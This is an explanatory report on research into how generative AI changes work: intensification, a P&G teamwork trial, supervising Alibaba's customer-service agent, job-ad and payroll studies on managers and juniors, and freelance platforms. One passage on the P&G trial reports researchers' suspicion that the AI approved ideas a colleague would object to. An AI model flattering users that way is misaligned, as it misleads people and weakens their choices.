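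The researchers found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and extended work into more hours of the day, including breaks and evenings. Laura Counts, writing for Berkeley's Haas School of Business, reports that people often did this without being asked, because AI made them feel able and willing to take on more. Work also became more fragmented. A passage quoted in Willison's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) describes employees writing code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, running several AI agents at once, or reviving tasks they had long put off because AI could handle them in the background. Willison, a programmer, recognises the pattern from his own work and finds the productivity gain exhausting.

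This seems to contradict the Microsoft trial, where regular users dealt with email in fewer sittings and spent less time on it in the evening. Much of the contradiction comes from what each method can detect. Dillon and colleagues found that "concentration time" rose by almost four hours a week among regular users, but they defined it as stretches of at least half an hour in the working day without any activity in Outlook. A designer who spends a morning switching between three AI agents with her inbox closed would be counted as concentrating. Their figure for work outside normal hours covers only email, so it would miss a prompt she sends to a chatbot at lunch or at ten in the evening.

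In their observational study, Ranganathan and Ye could see people switching between tasks and ask them why. But they had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that the technology company had a busy year for reasons unrelated to AI. beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026) quotes them as calling the research "in-progress". Dillon and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no measurable effect of workplace chatbots on hours or earnings. But average hours could stay flat even if work intensified at some firms, and they don't measure how much people do in each hour.

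The tools had also improved between the two studies. In 2023 an AI office assistant mainly summarised and drafted. By 2025 an employee could start work outside their own specialism and leave much of it to an agent. This makes it easier to add tasks without removing any.

Isarta's summary includes a warning that this pace can lead to poorer work and burnout. The pace could also change what employer and employee believe they owe each other. A designer might, for example, use AI in the evenings to write some of the code for her own prototypes because she enjoys it. After half a year, her manager may plan projects assuming she will keep doing it. Her contract and job title haven't changed and nobody told her to do the extra work, so she never had an obvious moment to ask for more pay.

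### Giving people AI or reorganising the work

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, varied how people worked together as well as whether they had an AI tool, while the studies described so far varied only the tool. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) each spent a day developing a product, packaging or marketing idea for their own business unit. P&G normally starts such work in small teams of research and commercial staff. The study randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair with one person from research and one from the commercial side, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Expert judges graded the proposals without knowing how they were produced.

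| | Alone | In a pair | Alone with AI | In a pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, in standard deviations above working alone | 0 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Share of proposals in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |

These figures allow a rough comparison between giving AI to existing teams and reorganising work around it. If P&G gives AI to its existing pairs, average quality rises from 0.24 to 0.39, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. If it also splits the pairs, the same two people produce two proposals instead of one, each about as good as a pair's. With AI, 15.0% of pairs' proposals reach the top tenth, compared with 7.7% of individuals' proposals, but two people working separately also have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.923²) that at least one of their proposals does. The shares are imprecise and the calculation treats the two proposals as independent.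 Even so, an employer looking only at these results would have little reason to keep the pairs.

AI also weakened the usual argument for pairing people from different departments. Working alone without AI, research staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. People working alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy during the day than pairs without it. According to PYMNTS's *How Generative AI Affects Teamwork at Companies*, AI cut the time taken by 16.4% for individuals and 12.7% for teams.

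Pairs working without AI were better at choosing among their ideas. Each individual or pair wrote down five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI chose the best of their five about half the time, and participants with AI about 37% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that AI tends to give approving responses to ideas a colleague would object to. The AI users' ideas were better on average, so they still produced better proposals. But an employer who splits pairs into individuals working with AI gets twice as many proposals and may lose some of the judgement needed to choose among them.

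The experiment probably understates how hard it is to get a team together, which P&G's own executives named as a problem. When one member of a pair did not turn up, the researchers moved the other to working alone. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), in which paid online participants made advertisements with another person or with an AI agent, likewise left out the 14% of human pairs in which one partner dropped out. The P&G experiment probably also understates the benefit of familiarity, because most pairs were strangers who met online for a day. Established colleagues know each other's blind spots, and they have to carry an idea through months of rework. P&G made gifts to Harvard Business School during the research, and one of the authors had earlier worked for the company as a paid consultant.

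### Supervising an agent that does whole tasks

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has tested both an assistant and an agent in customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial in early 2024 with 5,940 staff who had been in the job for less than a year. Some of them saw suggested replies in an extra box on the screen, but a person still conducted every conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial with 647 workers in August 2024 in which an agent handled entire eligible conversations. The workers who had the agent supervised those conversations and conducted all the others themselves. The agent trial therefore also redesigned the job, because workers spent part of the day overseeing work they used to do.

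Alibaba did not change its pay rules. Staff were paid by volume for conversations the agent was eligible to take, whether the agent or a person handled them, and these conversations counted as much as any other in workload assessments. This is an unusually clear case of employees sharing in the gain from software. However, the arrangement covered 17 days, and nothing in the design required Alibaba to keep it. Once one person can supervise many conversations at a time, the employer has an obvious reason to lower the rate for each. Payment by volume also gives staff little reason to read the agent's messages closely, and managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment caught fewer errors when their organisations already treated AI agents as staff.

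Customer service conversations are shorter and more standardised than work on a campaign or a budget, and the agent dates from 2024. A copywriter who oversees several agents would face the same questions about pay and checking, but counting conversations would not settle them.

### How long the trials lasted and who took part

| Trial | What people received | Length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
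| 66 large firms | An assistant in email, meetings and documents | Up to 24 weeks | Software logs |
| GitHub | A coding assistant | Two years | Public records of activity |
| European technology firm | An assistant with company knowledge, for whole teams | Three months | Networks and project counts |
| US technology firm | Various AI tools, used largely on staff's own initiative | Eight months | Observation and interviews |
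| P&G | An assistant, an hour's training and a set team structure | One day | Expert grades and surveys |
| Alibaba | An agent to supervise | 17 days | Conversation records |

Firms take time to reorganise, and Dillon and colleagues think their trial was too early and too thinly spread to show this happening. But the length of a study alone does not explain why results differ. Maintainers on GitHub shifted towards coding and the effect stayed stable over two years, probably because they could change their own mix of work without asking anyone.

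Employers also tend to end a trial just as longer-term effects might begin to appear. Alibaba gave its assistant to all staff the day after the first trial ended, and did the same with the agent. This is reasonable if a company likes the results, but it removes the comparison group, so nobody can tell from these trials whether a year later the tools had made staff faster, reduced their number or lowered their pay.

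The employers who agree to such research are also unusual. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that they are mostly large and well resourced, so smaller workplaces, where most people work, go unstudied. The firms in Dillon and colleagues' study had volunteered to be early users of Copilot, yet the average share of participants using it each week fell to about 37% by the final two months. Less interested firms would probably have seen less use and smaller savings.

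## Job advertisements and employment records: managers and junior professionals

Job advertisements, online résumés and payroll records cover thousands of firms over several years, unlike company trials. Researchers use them to look for changes in the jobs themselves, such as how many managers a firm wants and how many beginners it hires. But firms were not randomly assigned to face generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about eight months after the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years, so the effects of ChatGPT and the rate rises are hard to separate.

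### What employers ask of people who organise work

*Skill Deprioritization*, a paper in *Management Science*, covers 1,820 listed US companies in the 12 months before and the 12 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started from 33,832 skills that a data company had linked to job advertisements. With help from a language model and a final check by hand, they picked out 657 that concern organising work and sorted these into ten kinds. They then counted how many of each firm's monthly advertisements included skills of each kind.

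To estimate ChatGPT's effect they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The 966 affected firms belong to industries that mostly advertise jobs relying on abilities language models also have. The other 854 belong to less exposed industries. In its simplest form, the method computes

relative demand = (exposed firms after / exposed firms before) / (other firms after / other firms before)

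Suppose advertisements asking for scheduling skills fall from 100 to 72 a month at exposed firms and from 100 to 90 at less exposed firms. Relative demand is then 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8, a fall of 20%. Attributing this fall to ChatGPT assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Because the estimate is relative, it would also show a 20% fall if advertisements stayed at 100 at exposed firms and rose to 125 at the others.

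| Skill | Example | Relative change in demand | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Performance reviews | −23% | Yes |
| Dividing work into tasks | Scheduling, prioritising | −23% | Yes |
| Written communication | Report writing | −21% | Yes |
| Coordination | Working across departments | −21% | Yes |
| Conflict resolution | Calming disputes | −20% | No |
| Operational problems | Tracing the cause of a fault | −19% | Yes |
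| Live communication | Speaking in meetings | −18% | Yes |
| Designing incentives | Pay strategy | −14% | No |
| Assigning people and resources | Delegating authority | −9% | No |
| Staffing | Workforce planning | +18% | No |

The researchers conclude that firms expect to rely on human judgement for conflicts, incentives and staffing. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the last column. The estimated fall for conflict resolution is nearly as large as the one for coordination, but fewer advertisements mention it, so the estimate is less precise and compatible with anything from a 38% fall to a 3% rise. When the researchers classified firms by their share of non-routine cognitive jobs instead, demand for conflict resolution fell too. For staffing, the two groups of firms were already diverging before ChatGPT, so we can learn little from this method.

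Some of the declines may simply mean that exposed firms advertised fewer jobs of every kind. When the researchers accounted for each firm's total number of advertisements, the declines in task division and coordination remained. In separate tests that allowed the two groups to diverge somewhat even without ChatGPT, the most reliable declines included task division but not coordination. The others were in written communication, monitoring and operational problems.

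These results reflect employers' expectations more than completed reorganisation. An advertisement describes the person a firm wants to hire and does not change the work of existing staff. The period studied also ends in November 2023, three months after OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for companies. Demand for task division fell as much in the first three months after ChatGPT's release as it did later, and few large firms could have reorganised that fast. The fall in demand for monitoring, however, grew from about 15% to 25% after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which the researchers take as a sign that firms responded to better models and not just to publicity. But they measured industries' exposure to AI and did not observe whether any firm used it.

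Rising interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared nine months earlier, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and found no significant effects. This is evidence against that explanation, although higher rates can take a year or more to affect hiring. Most results also held when the researchers excluded firms in information and professional services, but they did not exclude finance firms.

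Exposed firms also advertised fewer managerial posts relative to other posts. The researchers expected this from a model in which problems queue for a manager's attention. If AI makes the time each problem takes more predictable, the queue gets shorter, and the manager can take on more people without keeping anyone waiting longer. They read the shift as a sign of wider spans of control, but advertisements do not record how many people report to each manager, so this evidence cannot settle whether spans widen from the start, as Farach predicts, or narrow first, as Xu and colleagues predict. The ten skills are also not exclusive to managers, since an advertisement for a copywriter may well list scheduling or report writing.

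### Fewer management layers, mostly before ChatGPT

Counting management layers directly is difficult because few firms publish organisation charts. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, inferred the layers of more than 3,100 listed US firms from career moves in online résumés. If junior analysts at a firm often become analysts but analysts rarely become junior analysts, the analyst's job ranks higher. If people move between two jobs in both directions, the jobs are probably on the same layer. The method covers the largest group of jobs connected by such moves in each firm, which may be only one division of a large company.

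Ewens and Giroud found that firms had fewer layers of hierarchy after adopting AI. They measured adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that sought AI staff or AI skills, so a firm whose employees only use a chatbot would not count. Their data run from 2016 to 2023, and ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so the result mostly concerns earlier kinds of AI, which could classify and predict but not draft a report.

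The evidence that firms flatten after adopting AI is also statistically weak. The number of layers in a firm changes little from year to year, and the results for all four measures of adoption were significant only at the 10% level. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in ten. The estimated number of layers also depends heavily on data and method. The October 2025 version puts the average firm at ten layers, while a revised version, in which Ewens and Giroud use 18.1 million résumés instead of 7 million, puts it at six. Both versions report flattening after AI adoption.

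Other changes at the same firms may explain part of this. A chief executive who wants a leaner company might hire AI specialists and remove managers as part of one plan. Firms also buy other software that reduces the need for supervision. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* argues that programs for coordinating tasks in real time should lower the share of managers, whether or not the firm uses AI.

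Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers of hierarchy promote more people from within and keep their staff longer. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a firm that cuts managers' jobs by removing a layer may also remove some of the promotions its junior staff were expecting.

### Hiring for other jobs or rewriting the same ones

An employer can respond to AI by hiring for different jobs, or by keeping the same job titles and changing the work. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured both responses in 9,373,092 US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. A language model listed the tasks in each advertisement and judged whether current generative AI could substantially cut the time each task takes without lowering quality. This gave each advertisement its own exposure score. Most earlier studies give each occupation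 one fixed score, and that method cannot detect when a firm still hires marketing managers but no longer asks them to write the newsletter.

Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. It depends on the share s of advertisements for each job and on that job's exposure e. The change splits into three parts, each added up over all jobs:

change in average exposure = Σ(Δs × e) + Σ(s × Δe) + Σ(Δs × Δe)

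Here s and e are the starting values and Δ means the change. The first part is reallocation, or hiring for different jobs. The second is job redesign, a change in the tasks within a continuing job. The third, the interaction, arises when the jobs that gain or lose advertisements are also the ones employers rewrite most.

For example, a consultancy advertises for research analysts and client managers:

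| | Share of advertisements, before | Share, after | Exposure, before | Exposure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research analyst | 50% | 30% | 60% | 58% |
| Client manager | 50% | 70% | 30% | 23% |
| Average | | | 45% | 33.5% |

Average exposure falls by 11.5 percentage points.

1. If only the mix of jobs had changed, it would have fallen to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39%, so reallocation accounts for 6 points.
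2. If only the job descriptions had changed, it would have fallen to 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 23 = 40.5%, so redesign accounts for 4.5 points.
3. The remaining point is the interaction. The firm now hires more client managers, whose job it has rewritten more.

Reallocation accounts for 52% of the total fall, redesign for 39% and the interaction for 9%. Wang and colleagues found similar shares of 52%, 39.5% and 8.5% for the US economy from the third quarter of 2023 onwards. Shifts between occupations explain about nine tenths of the part that observable job features can account for.

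Reallocation leaves analysts with fewer openings, while redesign keeps the usual job title but changes the work. An applicant learns about the change before signing, but an employee who already holds the job may find out only when the tasks change. This kind of redesign fits Garicano, Li and Wu's weak bundle, in which a job loses the tasks that AI can do and survives in a narrower form.

Senior posts changed first, and reallocation accounts for about 71% of the change among them. Among junior posts, reallocation, redesign and the interaction between the two all mattered. Senior advertisements also had higher exposure on average than junior ones. Many people in the debate assume that junior posts are more exposed because beginners do more of the drafting, but senior professionals also write, analyse and plan.

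The percentages are shares of a fall in average exposure, not counts of lost jobs, and exposure could fall in the same way while total hiring grew. Advertisements are also an imperfect record of the work, since employers reuse old wording or change it to attract applicants. But interest rates explain redesign less easily than reallocation. When credit is expensive, a bank has a reason to hire fewer analysts, but no obvious reason to remove summarising from the job description.

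### Fewer juniors at firms that adopt generative AI

A drop in job advertisements hurts beginners most, because people already in work can keep their jobs while hiring is slow. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online résumés to track the staff of 281,111 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one person to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up less than 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

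From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted generative AI and at other firms. From the first quarter of 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing as before.

A firm that is doing badly might lose junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, and then compared that gap between firms that adopted generative AI and firms that did not. Suppose an adopter's junior staff fall from 100 to 93 while its senior staff rise from 100 to 104, and at another firm juniors rise from 100 to 101 and seniors from 100 to 103. The ratio of juniors to seniors is then 0.89 at the adopter and 0.98 at the other firm, or about 9% lower at the adopter. A downturn that reduced the adopter's junior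 and senior staff by the same proportion would not change this figure. The actual estimate was also about 9%, and within adopters the fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to generative AI.

The decline in junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI came entirely from hiring, which fell by about four juniors per firm per quarter. These firms did not dismiss more juniors, fewer juniors left than before, and slightly more were promoted. The paper reports the fall in hiring as about 80%, but it appears to compare adopters with the average for all firms, which are much smaller. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the fall is probably closer to 25%. On this evidence, employers have largely kept whatever they promised the juniors they already had, while people seeking junior jobs, to whom they had promised nothing, lost out.

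At adopters, tasks that AI can do also became less common in advertisements for junior posts but not senior ones, although the result for juniors is only marginally significant. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that tasks previously done by seniors moved into junior jobs. In the writing experiments, AI often brought weaker performers close to stronger ones, so firms might have given beginners more demanding work, but so far they seem not to have. The experiments kept everyone on the same task, so they did not test what happens when an employer removes it from junior jobs.

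In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report a similar pattern by age, using records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

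The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work, especially for experienced workers. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice and mentoring. These gains fit Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. The results are also consistent with Xu and colleagues' model for firms where AI automates junior work.

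Base pay has hardly changed. The bargaining formula predicts lower pay when an employer's alternatives improve, but cutting the pay of existing staff is awkward, and an employer can hire fewer people instead. The records also exclude bonuses and shares, where a change might appear first.

Earlier kinds of AI may have had the opposite effect on juniors. Ewens and Giroud cite a finding by Tania Babina and co-authors that firms with more AI job advertisements tended to have a larger share of junior staff. If that is right, a firm's experience with AI before 2022 is a poor guide to how generative AI will affect its entry-level jobs.

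### Interest rates, ageing and the date of the decline

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that Federal Reserve policy explains the decline in junior jobs better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells generative AI, but others can check their evidence. They draw on more than 238 million US job advertisements. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and had fallen sharply by the end of that year, a month after ChatGPT's release.

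They add that nearly half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service staff, the two examples in the first version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' research, had happened by June 2023. Companies could not connect ChatGPT's model to their own software until March of that year. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

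Iscenko and Curto Millet also offer an explanation for the age pattern that doesn't assume employers prefer older workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of people of every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would leave no 22-year-olds, and the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter. Older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues would age into them. A general hiring freeze would therefore look like a loss of junior jobs. Consistent with this explanation, junior and senior advertisements in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. Wang and colleagues' finding that employers changed their senior hiring first also fits a broad slowdown better than one aimed at beginners.

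The ageing argument is stronger for 2023 than for 2026. Everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was 21 or younger in the spring of 2022, so that year's hiring freeze cannot by itself have kept them out. For the gap to widen to 19%, hiring of young people in exposed occupations must have stayed low for years afterwards. Interest rates peaked well before the gap reached that size. Something other than AI could still be the cause, but it would have to have continued to hold hiring down after rates stopped rising.

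The two sides also disagree about which jobs are sensitive to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive, and point out that these industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Advertisements in exposed occupations also fell more steeply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

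Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using data from a 2020 study that Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited. In those data, the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates, while construction is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did worse than average among both rate-sensitive and less sensitive occupations. These findings weaken the interest-rate explanation but do not rule it out, because the rate-sensitivity data are less detailed than the AI exposure scores and do not separate young workers from older ones.

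Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether adopters were unusually sensitive to interest rates. If they were, their junior employment should have shrunk more than other firms' after unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021, but it did not. However, no rise in those years was as steep as the one that began in 2022, and a firm that copes with a small increase may still freeze hiring after a large one. They also compared juniors and seniors within broad industries, but the information industry, for example, includes both software companies and newspapers, which may react differently.

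When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of the firm's overall hiring, the decline became significant only in 2024. They concede to critics that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date fits better with the speed at which companies adopt software, but less well with Hosseini and Lichtinger's results, where the fall begins in early 2023.

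Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute their early date to anticipation. A firm that expects to automate a job within two years has a reason not to fill it now, because leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, which shows that executives were paying attention. *Skill Deprioritization* uses the same idea to explain why advertisements changed so soon. But nobody has observed these expectations directly. The argument implies that firms would resume hiring juniors if they found that they had overestimated the technology. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure was still growing in mid-2026.

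The study of ADP's employment records lists several cautions about its own findings. The gap between more and less exposed young workers shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but in the 2026 revision they depend more on the choice of method. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, mainly because of the education, health care and public administration sectors.

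Evidence from other sources is mixed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in a US household survey that unemployment rose less for workers with higher AI exposure. That survey is too small to give reliable figures for narrow age groups, so it could miss job losses confined to people in their early twenties. Danish employment registers also show weaker employment among young workers, but no link to AI use. In Sweden, however, Lodefalk and co-authors, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, compared workers within the same employers. They found that since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 has risen slightly.

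## Freelance markets and creative occupations

A freelance client can react to AI much faster than an employer can. Someone who needs a product description posts the job on a platform such as Upwork and offers a fixed price or an hourly rate. Freelancers apply, the client picks one, and the contract ends on delivery. The client owes no notice period and has promised nothing about training, promotion or future work, so trying ChatGPT for the next description breaks no unwritten agreement. The client has also separated the task from any larger job, so the task lacks the protection of the strong bundles Garicano describes. Employees, by contrast, do many different tasks, so AI can take over some of their work without changing employment statistics, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out.

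### The first months after ChatGPT

Three teams used difference-in-differences to measure changes on freelance platforms in 2022 and 2023. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed the jobs and earnings of about 80,000 freelancers. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted the jobs clients posted. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million job posts into 116 skill groups.

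| | Platform and period | Affected work | Compared with | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Writing and editing | Less affected occupations | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Hui and colleagues | The same | Design, images and art, after the image generators of 2022 | Less affected occupations | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | A leading global platform, the eight months after ChatGPT's release | Writing and coding | Manual-intensive work | Posts −21% |
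| Demirci and colleagues | The same platform, after the image generators | Image creation | Manual-intensive work | Posts −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | An unnamed global platform, January 2021 to September 2023 | Work a non-expert could do with a language model | Work that language models hardly help with | Posts −25% |

The 2% and 21% declines conflict less than they appear to. Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs clients posted, while Hui and colleagues counted the jobs each freelancer got, and included only freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023. If posts fall by 21% and a fifth of the freelancers leave, those who remain have only about 1% fewer jobs each. Hui and colleagues' data also covers only the first five months after ChatGPT's release.

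Teutloff and colleagues' 25% fall in posts for substitutable work is measured relative to posts for other work. They estimated the effect on the logarithm of weekly posts, and their coefficient of −0.28 corresponds to a fall of about a quarter (e^−0.28 − 1). The number of posts for substitutable work fell by only 7%, and the rest of the gap arose because demand for other work grew. However, the comparison group included graphic design and illustration, which the first ChatGPT could not do but image generators could. If those generators were already reducing demand for illustrators, the comparison understates the loss to writers and translators.

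Job posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59% and those for property descriptions by 52%, relative to unaffected work, while posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%, and demand for people who build AI chatbots nearly tripled. The declines were largest for jobs of up to three weeks, at about 25%. For longer jobs, the estimated declines ranged from 6% to 13%, and none was statistically significant.

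Clients on this platform can say how experienced a freelancer they want, which allows a check on the common belief that beginners lost most.

| Experience the client asked for | Substitutable work | Work where AI speeds up an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | −17% | −15% |
| Intermediate | −24% | −3% |
| Experienced | −26% | −4% |

Novices did no worse than other freelancers in work that AI can replace, such as blog writing and translation, but they did worse in work such as web development, where AI helps experts but cannot replace them. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies now give the simpler tasks in such work to their own junior staff, who have become more productive with AI. They did not test this, and it does not fit easily with the fall in junior hiring that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at firms adopting generative AI.

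Hui and colleagues found no evidence that higher past earnings, ratings or hourly rates softened freelancers' losses, and "suggestive evidence" that top freelancers lost more. The publisher's release, INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, reports a stronger result, that each additional 1% of past earnings meant a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. Taken literally, this means a freelancer who had earned 10% more than another would have lost an extra 17% of her income. That is hard to reconcile with an average loss of about 5%, so the paper's cautious wording is the better guide.

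### What has happened since

These results are all early, mostly from the time of GPT-3.5. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the most exposed category, fell by 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters, so the decline has continued but has not been a collapse. The sample again leaves out people who closed their accounts, so the true loss is probably larger.

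Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know what clients now pay attention to. They predicted each freelancer's number of contracts from four sets of facts: self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and hourly rate. They divided the prediction among the four sets using Shapley values, which average what each set adds over every order in which the sets can be included. For example, suppose a model uses only reputation and price, the average freelancer gets 2 contracts, and the model predicts 4 for one freelancer from reputation alone, 3 from price alone and 6 from both. Reputation adds 2 contracts if it is included first and 3 if it is included after price, so its Shapley value is 2.5. Price adds 1 if it is included first and 2 if it is included after reputation, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

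reputation = ½ × [(4 − 2) + (6 − 3)] = 2.5

price = ½ × [(3 − 2) + (6 − 4)] = 1.5

Together they account for the 4 contracts by which she beats the average.

In the most exposed category, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation to demand fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the figures were 10.1% and 1.8%. Much of the 7.8% fall is arithmetic, because the four contributions must add up to total demand, which fell by 7.0%. The arithmetic does not explain the rise for price, which fits with the findings that freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage and that work moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, meaning that clients treat one freelancer's work as much like another's. Clients have a reason to do so, since weaker writers caught up with stronger ones in Noy and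 Zhang's experiment. The main weakness is that the researchers saw profiles and rates only as they stood in March 2026.

Applications have also become less useful to clients for judging freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang cite a study of an online labour market in which an AI tool led applicants to tailor their cover letters more closely to the job, but tailored letters then did less to improve their chances of a reply. Another study they cite found that job posts drafted by AI were more generic and gave applicants less information.

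Client firms' spending records show a steeper fall. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from Ramp, the spending-management company that employs him. The share of these firms' spending going to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, AI spending rose by only 3 cents for each dollar that marketplace spending fell.

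That ratio exaggerates the saving. It leaves out the time staff spend instructing the AI and checking its output. Stevens also selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and the most exposed group spent at least three quarters of its budget on it. Few firms sustain that share for three years, with or without AI. Stevens notes that this group's spending was already unusually high in late 2021. Some firms may also have hired their favourite freelancers directly, which would look in these records like a loss of work.

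### Fewer small clients, larger projects

Fiverr's results suggest that cheap, simple jobs are disappearing faster than spending is. The platform, where many freelancers sell small services at set prices, had 2.7 million active buyers in the second quarter of 2026, about 21% fewer than a year before, while revenue fell by only 10%, according to CFi.CN's *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026). The chief executive blamed language models for automating writing and translation, and said that projects above $1,000 in programming, technology and design were still growing.

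Upwork has held up better. Upwork (2026) told investors that clients bought $914 million of services through it in the third quarter of 2026 and that average spending per active client had risen by 8% to $5,418. Work by freelancers with AI skills grew by 55% to $112 million, or about 12% of the total. That is roughly $40 million more than a year earlier, far too little to change the direction of the whole market. StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Upwork had cut its revenue forecast for the year from $775 million to $740 million in the summer.

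Executives at both companies also blame changes in internet search. In PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026), Fiverr's chief executive describes a fundamental upheaval in search, and Upwork's managers say that people who used to come across the platform through web searches increasingly ask AI assistants instead. A platform could thus lose clients to AI even if AI did none of the freelancers' work. The decline in search traffic would not explain why translation did worse than music production on the same platform, unless most clients who arrived through search were buying short texts.

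### Writers, translators, illustrators and video makers

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), the most recent occupation-level study, compares the work clients post on Upwork with what people ask ChatGPT to do. Three of the six authors work at OpenAI and three at Upwork, and both companies would like AI and freelancers to be seen as partners. The last column of the table follows from the first two.

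| Category on Upwork | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
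| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Writers are still losing ground more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Content writing accounts for 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues could match to a category, so many people evidently now draft text they might once have paid someone else to write. Between early 2023 and early 2025, job posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall.

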